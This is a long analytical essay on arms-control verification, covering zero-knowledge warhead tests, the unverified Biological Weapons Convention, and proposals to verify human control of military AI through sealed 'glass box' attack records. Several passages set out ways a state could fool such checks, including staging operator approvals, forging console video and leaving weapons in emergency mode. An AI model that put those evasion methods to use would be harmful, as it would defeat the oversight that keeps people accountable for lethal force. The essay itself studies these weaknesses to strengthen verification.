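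The two countries also jointly designed an information barrier, using simple electronics that both could understand. In the exercise, seals and escorts allowed the inspectors to follow the object through dismantlement. But the device could confirm only that the declared material was present, so the inspectors had no independent proof that the original object was a weapon. Even a perfect chain of custody can't show that the original declaration was true, just as a cryptographic commitment can't show that a caseworker's note was true.

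### A test that never measures the secret

Digital zero-knowledge proofs prove statements about data. Alexander Glaser, a physicist at Princeton, proposed a physical version with Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It needs no information barrier because nobody ever records the secret measurement.

Suppose Peggy has two cups of 60 marbles and wants to prove to Victor that the cups hold the same number without revealing that number. In private, she puts 40 marbles into each of two buckets. Victor then decides which cup she empties into which bucket, and he counts 100 marbles in both. He already knew that each bucket would hold 100 if Peggy was honest, so the count doesn't reveal how many marbles were in each cup.

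If one cup holds only 45 marbles, Peggy can put 55 in the bucket meant for it so that the total is still 100. But if Victor pairs the cups and buckets the other way, he counts 85 and 115. She has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round and about a 3% chance of getting through five rounds undetected.

In the warhead test, the host plays Peggy and the detectors are the buckets. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid that are ready to boil. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a bubble, and the bubbles stay, so the count adds up over several exposures. A test works like this:

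1. The two sides agree on the number of bubbles that each detector should show after an exposure with nothing in front of it, say 1,200.
2. In private, the host exposes each detector in advance. If a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles at one position, the host preloads that detector with 900.
3. The inspector chooses the angle of the test, then decides at random which set of detectors goes behind the trusted reference warhead and which go behind the items under inspection.
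4. A beam of neutrons passes through each object, while both sides measure the beam's strength.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles.

Every detector behind a genuine warhead shows about 1,200 bubbles. If the host has replaced part of the warhead with something that lets more neutrons through, say enough to add 380 bubbles, the detector behind that part shows about 1,280.

The inspector must also be unable to learn the secret from random variation in the counts. Neutron counts vary by about their square root, so a total of 1,200 bubbles should vary by about 35. If the host could preload exactly 900 bubbles each time, only the 300 from the warhead would vary, by about 17. After many tests, the inspector could work out the secret 300 from this smaller variation. Preloading with neutrons avoids this because the 900 varies too.

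*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) showed in simulations that the method could detect the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, 7% of the total, from one part of a test object. Lower-energy neutrons could also distinguish weapons-grade plutonium from a less pure kind in a sphere of the same size.

#### The 2016 experiment

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of the method on real objects at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, arranged in a pattern under an aluminium hood, stood in for a warhead. A generator fired 14-million-electronvolt neutrons through them at a row of seven bubble detectors about 110 centimetres away. Each exposure made about 120 bubbles per detector, and the researchers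 added up ten exposures, for a total of about 1,191 per detector.

The team tested one item identical to the reference and four fakes. The score in the table combines the deviations at all seven detectors, and a genuine item scores 7 on average.

| Item under the hood | Score | Chance of a genuine item scoring this high |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | 453 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
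| One steel cube added or removed (two fakes) | 133 and 88 | At most about 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The method easily caught the cruder fakes, but the evidence against the last one is much weaker. It would pass if the parties agreed to reject only items with a chance below 1%. A 5% threshold would catch it, but would also reject one genuine item in 20. Longer exposures would help, because the real difference between the objects grows faster than the random variation.

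Philippe and colleagues also calculated a dishonest host's chance of escaping detection. Suppose the host presents nine fakes alongside one genuine reference warhead and prepares nine of the ten detector sets to match the fakes. The host is certain to escape only if the inspector happens to use the remaining set on the reference warhead, which is a one-in-ten chance. If a mismatched test still passes 10% of the time, the host's overall chance of escaping is at most 19%. A second independent round would cut that to about 4%.

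#### Objections from Sandia

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, reviewed the 2014 proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. Their main objection is that the test only shows that objects are alike, so a set of identical empty containers would pass. Inspectors therefore need a reference warhead that they have some other reason to trust, such as one they picked themselves from a deployed missile, and they have to guard it between inspections.

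They also pointed out that the method protects secrets only when the test succeeds. If the neutron generator stopped at the start, the inspector would see the preloaded pattern, effectively a negative image of the warhead. A slightly misplaced object would show its edges. Glaser and Goldston suggested photographing the detectors and leaving the film undeveloped, as a form of cryptographic commitment, while the host checked the detectors in private. Once the host released the detectors, they would be compared with the film.

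The experiment used neither plutonium nor a real warhead, and it tested only one angle and one neutron energy. Princeton University (2016) listed unsolved problems, including how to confirm that the reference warhead is genuine, who should keep the preloaded detectors, and how to fire neutrons safely at real weapons. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) describes a competing method that hides the measurement with a physical version of a hash, also without electronics. No treaty uses either method, and neither can find a warhead that the host never declared.

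### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme to tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments had no right to visit the plant. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, and scientists later showed that most of the victims had been downwind of the plant on the same day.

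Governments spent years negotiating an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that inspections would expose drug companies' secrets without catching cheats. Their argument had some merit, because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a small sample can produce a large stock within weeks. This leaves inspectors with few distinctive objects to count. But even weak inspections at Sverdlovsk would have made it harder for the Soviet Union to keep blaming the 1979 anthrax outbreak on tainted meat.

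### What carries over to software

AI systems resemble germs more than missiles because they are easy to copy and hide. A large missile is around 20 metres long and comes from a known factory. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes, and a fast office connection of ten gigabits a second can copy it in under six minutes. New START gave the host an hour to freeze movement at a base. In that hour, a ministry could copy an undeclared targeting system to another site, delete the original and install the approved one. Traces of nerve agent can survive in pipes and soil for much longer than an hour, but a careful administrator can wipe a server. Inspectors can count chips and servers, but they can't tell from the count which software the machines ran last month.

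Software has an advantage over warheads because its hash can serve as an identifier that nobody can move to a different file. An overseer that holds the hash of the approved version can check a copy exactly, without neutron measurements or a margin of error. The reference is also easier to keep safe than a warhead. But changing one number in a forbidden model gives it a new hash, so a list of hashes can confirm declared systems and can't find hidden ones.

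Agreed baselines are partly political. New START counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20, because the two sides preferred a crude rule they could check to an accurate one they couldn't. American agencies and their critics still disagree about when AI is "a principal basis" for a decision. A rule covering any system whose output appears on the reviewer's screen would include some trivial tools, but an inspector could apply it in minutes. Canada's directive comes close to such a rule.

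Random selection works better for software than for missiles, because an inspector can draw 150 decision records almost as easily as one. Marleau and colleagues considered the inspector's late choice one of the most important parts of the warhead method, and it doesn't depend on neutrons. As with spot checks on AI suppliers, the agency would have to commit to its records before inspectors chose which ones to check. Inspectors could also choose at the last minute which of several identical servers to test and which to take away and examine.

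Reciprocity is much harder to reproduce for AI decisions. Each side in New START let inspectors in partly because it wanted access to the other side's bases, and each stopped sharing information when the other did. Anna, whose housing benefit the city ended, has nothing the city wants to inspect, so courts and auditors have to apply the pressure that a rival state would. Two governments could in principle open their AI records to each other, but records of how a military picks targets would be far more useful to an enemy than a count of covered warheads, especially during a war.

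Most of these treaties imposed weak consequences for refusal. Russia closed its bases to inspectors and lost access to American data, but no court could enforce the limits. Domestic law can impose stronger consequences. The Dutch state lost the court case over SyRI, its fraud-detection system, after refusing to explain how the system worked. The United Nations mission that investigated the Minab strike had no power to penalize Washington for its silence.

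## Verifying human control of weapons

The US government could ignore the UN's questions about Minab partly because no treaty obliges a state to show who or what chose a target. Governments have promised several times to keep people in control of weapons, but no foreign inspector has the right to check whether they do. American and Russian inspectors once had the right to check each other's missiles.

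### What states have promised

The US Defense Department has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Its Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition left out any weapon that the owner can switch off after launch. UN talks on the subject began in Geneva in 2014 and had produced no treaty by the end of 2025.

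Promises about nuclear weapons are more specific. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A 2022 American policy was broader, promising human involvement in every action critical to *informing* such a decision. If AI software analyzes radar data and warns a president that 30 missiles will land in ten minutes, the president still decides whether to launch. The 2024 pledge therefore holds, even though the software has largely determined what the president believes.

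Outsiders can't check a state's pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, because launch procedures are among its most closely guarded secrets. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead, and the public learned of it only after the Cold War. But most leaders want to make the launch decision themselves, so this pledge is probably easier to keep than one about conventional weapons.

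Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

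The first version would require a person to help choose every target. A single human order to start the war with Iran would have satisfied the second, whatever the software did afterwards. No text settles which version is right. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, and in its account China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

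### The defence bill in Congress

Congress may write some of the American policy into law. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee then put parts of it into its draft of the annual defence bill. Kelly's office (2026) lists this among his achievements, but Liang gives more of the credit to Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, whose bill the committee's text mostly follows.

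Kelly's original bill would require autonomous weapons and other military AI to record target-selection data, the system's "decision logic" and the operator's actions well enough to allow a review after an attack. The bill covers AI "capability" as well as weapons, so it probably also covers targeting software such as Maven. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of incidents, including cases where a system picked a target against the commander's intent but nobody fired. Its testing office would publish test standards and would have to certify any weapon that can choose and attack targets without supervision.

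These rules would create much of the evidence that outsiders lack, but the record-keeping duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", the Pentagon would hold the records, and Congress would hear about incidents in classified briefings. Liang's summary of the committee's text mentions records of target-selection data and logic but not of operators' actions. If the final law doesn't require records of those actions, the records will lack the best evidence of whether a person made the decision. The text bans AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets.

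The provisions are not yet law. The Senate committee approved the defence bill by 18 votes to 9 (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Kelly voted against it because of its cost and Trump's conduct of the war with Iran. The House committee's version would only require the Pentagon to update its directive, taking many of the same issues into account. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's was still the committee draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers had not passed a common text by early December.

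The administration has been loosening its own rules. In January the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. Trump's June memorandum then gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Because an internal policy can change that fast, a human-control rule would be much more secure as a law, which would also give courts and auditors a fixed standard.

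### Why counting weapons can't settle it

Suppose a drone's software recognises a truck, draws a box around it on the operator's screen and waits for the operator to press a button. If a programmer sets the waiting time to zero, the drone attacks by itself. The drone looks the same after the change, so inspectors who counted and measured such drones, as they did missiles under New START, could not tell whether the operator or the software decides to attack.

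Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, compared the conversion to throwing a switch. The two physicists were writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on autonomous weapons. They noted that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to verify, because inspectors could see that a vehicle has no room for people. But armies now depend heavily on armed drones, so few would accept such a ban.

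A weapon's behaviour in combat gives some evidence of whether people control it. If five operators control a swarm that hits 200 targets in a minute, each has 1.5 seconds per target, which is too little time to judge any of them. The owner could still say that people approved the targets beforehand. A drone that finds a new target after jamming cuts its radio link is working alone, but from the ground it can look much like one that is still following a target its operator picked. Some Ukrainian and Russian drones already follow operator-picked targets after losing their link.

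In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) list ways to verify limits on military software, including observable behaviour, intrusive inspections, and limits on a weapon's physical features or on computing hardware. They consider verification difficult for any software-based capability but not always impossible.

Gubrud and Altmann also expected that a state would struggle to hide a programme for powerful autonomous weapons, because it would need large-scale tests. This argument is weaker today because developers can do much of their testing in simulation. They can also use every mission with a human operator to check how often the software would have picked the same target.

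### A sealed record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann concluded that inspectors can't realistically prove that software has no autonomous mode. They proposed checking individual attacks afterwards instead, under a treaty that requires a human decision for each one:

1. Each state registers its remotely operated weapons with a treaty organisation. It fits recorders called "glass boxes" to the weapons and to the operators' consoles. Unlike a black box, a glass box has published hardware and software.
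2. The operator and the commander each carry a physical key containing an identity code, and the weapon won't work without the keys.
3. When the operator selects a target and fires, the console saves the preceding stretch of data. It includes what the operator saw, the commands, the identity codes and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
4. The console's glass box stores a hash of this record (a short code that changes if anyone alters the record) and the time of the command. The state keeps the record itself.
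5. The console sends the hash and time to the weapon. The weapon's glass box stores them, along with the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data.
6. The organisation's inspectors visit periodically, check the glass boxes and collect the hashes and times.
7. If there is enough evidence to suspect that a weapon attacked on its own, the organisation asks for the record of that attack. The state chooses which details to reveal, and the hash shows whether anyone has changed them.

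The treaty would require commanders to hold fire unless they had enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. Operators would have to take one unmistakable action to select an ambiguous target and another to attack it. Gubrud and Altmann thought the Pentagon's directive was too vague on this point, since an operator might satisfy it just by saying "Go".

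#### The truck on the border road

Suppose a drone destroys a truck on a border road and kills four farm workers. The neighbouring state says the drone chose the truck on its own, and the treaty organisation opens an inquiry. The table shows what the organisation could learn.

| Part of the record | Before the inquiry | After the state releases the details |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of the truck | Nothing | Operator pressed "select" at 14:32:07 |
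| Command to fire | 14:32:19 | Operator pressed "fire" at 14:32:19 |
| Launch | 14:32:20 | 14:32:20 |
| Operator's screen | Hash only | Video of the truck, labelled "armed vehicle, 91%" |
| Who was in charge | Hash only | Codes for one operator and one commander |
| Drone's position and sensor settings | Hash only | Withheld |
| Other attacks that day | Hashes and times | Withheld |

The times are consistent with a human command, because the missile launched one second after the operator pressed the button. If the drone had fired at 14:32:17, or its glass box held no code from the console, the state would have to explain the discrepancy. The two clocks would have to agree to well within a second, and the analysis would have to allow for the delay on the radio link.

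The record also shows that software suggested the target and that the operator took 12 seconds to attack it. The claim that a person fired is true, but the attack may still have broken the treaty, because the commander may have relied on the software's label. Investigators could watch the same video and judge whether the boxes on the truck looked more like ammunition or tomatoes.

To let the state release only part of a record, the console would have to hash each part separately and combine the hashes in a hash tree, as a court could with the paragraphs of a redacted opinion. The 2013 paper doesn't describe this step. Without it, the state would have to reveal the video's sensor settings to prove that the video is genuine.

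An enemy who stole the organisation's database could learn from the times stored with the hashes when a drone unit was busiest and perhaps when its shifts changed. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that a thief would find only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes. As with other secret records, the state could instead lodge one padded hash a day and reveal exact times only in an inquiry.

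### Later proposals

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers ways inspectors could detect, before a weapon is fired, whether it contains AI and what the AI could control. For example, inspectors might check whether the chip that recognises targets has any electrical connection to the trigger. This is more realistic than reading all of a weapon's code, and if there is no connection, changing the software can't make the weapon fire by itself. But on most modern drones one computer does nearly everything, so a state would have to design its weapons for inspection from the start.

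Much of the recent research on verifying international AI agreements concerns large-scale development and use. Its proposals include security features inside AI chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and programmes that protect whistleblowers. The first two suit data centres with thousands of advanced chips, but monitoring large data centres could miss military systems that need little computing power. A drone can recognise trucks with one small chip, and a system that produces 1,000 targeting recommendations a day needs only a small part of one powerful chip's time. Whistleblowers are more useful here, because an operator would know whether the drones had been firing on their own.

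*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for several states to verify military AI together, using methods that protect their secrets, instead of each state checking itself. It suggests that computing power may track risk more closely in military AI than in AI generally, so treaties could be based on limits on computing power. This hypothesis may hold for systems that plan campaigns, but it seems doubtful for small drones, where a program that needs little computing power can take the decision away from a human. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is cautiously optimistic about verification, but doubts that industry's methods will protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control.

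None of these proposals was designed for targeting software such as Maven, which recommends targets hours or days before anyone launches a missile. The 2013 scheme could cover it with one change, which is for the command to seal a record when an officer approves each target rather than at launch. The crew that launches a missile at fixed coordinates may see nothing of the target, so a record sealed at launch would prove only that someone pressed a button. The record should include the software's recommendation, the dates of the images and database entries, and what the officer opened. After the Minab strike, such a record could have shown whether anyone had seen a recent picture of the school.

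A government could do this without a treaty. Kelly's bill would already require much of the record. If the Pentagon also had to give a court or a congressional committee a hash of the record each day, nobody could rewrite it undetected after a disaster.

### Objections and replies

A state could stage records of human control. The simplest way, which requires no forgery, is to have an operator press the button each time the software picks a target. Sealed records would expose some of this, because an inquiry could see how much time passed between selection and attack. Planting false targets to see whether operators reject them would be a better test, although it could lead to a real attack on one.

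Forgery has become easier since 2013 because AI can now produce a convincing video of hands on a keyboard, and the glass box stores the hash of whatever the console sends it. To prevent such forgery, the camera would have to sign its own footage, and the organisation would have to trust the camera. The glass boxes also stay with the state between inspections, so they are as exposed to tampering as secure chips in an agency's own building. Lodging hashes every day would leave a state less time for tampering.

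Many of today's cheap drones destroy themselves when they hit the target, so the weapon's glass box would be lost too. Fitting one could also cost more than the drone. The console's record would survive, but investigators would have much less to compare it with. A state might also leave some of its drones unregistered and then deny owning them.

#### Emergency modes

Some weapons have to react faster than people can. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt systems that shoot down incoming missiles and shells, if a person supervises them and they protect places or vehicles with people inside. These systems would have to wait for a human decision for as long as was safe, and could never attack people. Kelly's bill similarly doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision.

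Even a defensive weapon can kill the wrong people. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software.

A state could undermine verification by leaving the emergency mode on permanently. Gubrud and Altmann therefore wanted safeguards on the exempt systems too. If the glass box also recorded each switch into and out of emergency mode, investigators could compare those times with the threats the system faced. A battery that spent 29 days out of 30 in emergency mode while facing only two attacks would be abusing the exemption.

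Jamming is a harder case. Under the 2013 rules, a drone that loses contact with its operator must not attack a new target. An army whose links were all jammed would lose much of its force by obeying, so it would be tempted to call each loss of contact an emergency.

#### Data that reveals tactics

Lamberth and Scharre quote Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's point that, in all arms control, enough transparency to show that one side is complying may also reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, argues that AI makes this worse. Each extra check may expose valuable information, but attempts to limit the exposure leave doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more checks. Better AI also lets inspectors infer more from what they see.

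Sealed records avoid part of this problem, because outsiders get almost nothing until they have grounds to suspect a particular attack. A hash adds only a few bytes to the weapon's existing radio link. But an inquiry would reveal secrets, since ten seconds of video show how sharp a drone's camera is and how far it can see. Neutral investigators could watch the video on the state's premises and publish only their conclusion, as cleared overseers do. The visits to collect the hashes are a bigger obstacle, because no army would want foreign inspectors in its control rooms during a war. The glass boxes would have to send their hashes out instead.

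#### Reasons to join

The states with the best autonomous weapons have the least reason to accept limits. The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) cites Sean Watts's finding that highly effective weapons have historically been hard to regulate. Gubrud and Altmann assumed that the treaty's members would accept inspections as long as they were cheap and revealed little.

Gubrud and Altmann replied in a later article, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, that a state couldn't be sure of hiding an illegal attack from an inquiry, and that this risk should outweigh "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". Those benefits looked more hypothetical then than they do now, after the large-scale use of drones in Ukraine. Gubrud and Altmann made a stronger argument that member states could use their records to refute false accusations. An army that follows the rules would gain from this only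 if people believed its records, and the American government has not yet released even its own inquiry into Minab.

States sometimes comply with weapons bans that have no inspection system. Gubrud and Altmann mention the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect. Neither weapon would have won a war, though, so states lost little by giving them up.

### Weaker measures

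Governments can do several things without a treaty. Each gives less assurance than sealed records but also asks for less.

An incident channel lets one military quickly tell another that a weapon has malfunctioned. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters between their warships and on regular meetings to discuss violations. The agreement needed no inspectors because each navy could see how the other behaved. After an earlier summit in September 2026, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios. If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship, Beijing could use the channel to say that the software had failed. Washington couldn't check this at once, but it could ask for the drone's records and track over the years how often such explanations proved true.

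Warnings can also be useful before an incident. The War on the Rocks article calls an agreement to warn rivals of new capabilities weaker than a limit, but says it could make surprises less damaging without restricting either side.

A state could cut a drone's radio link in front of foreign observers and let them watch it hold fire. This would prove only that one drone, running one version of its software, held fire that day. The demonstration would be stronger evidence if the state also gave the observers a hash of that software. Armies often recover crashed enemy drones, and an opponent that could read the software on one could check it against the hash. Encryption on the drone would often prevent this, and even a harmless update would change the hash.

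Shared test standards could start with those that Kelly's bill would have the Pentagon publish. These would include benchmarks for reliability and for how well people and machines work together, and the testing office would have to retest a weapon after any significant software update. If other countries adopted the same benchmarks, they could compare how often trained operators reject a wrong target. Each country would still report its own results, unless it let others plant the wrong targets in its tests.
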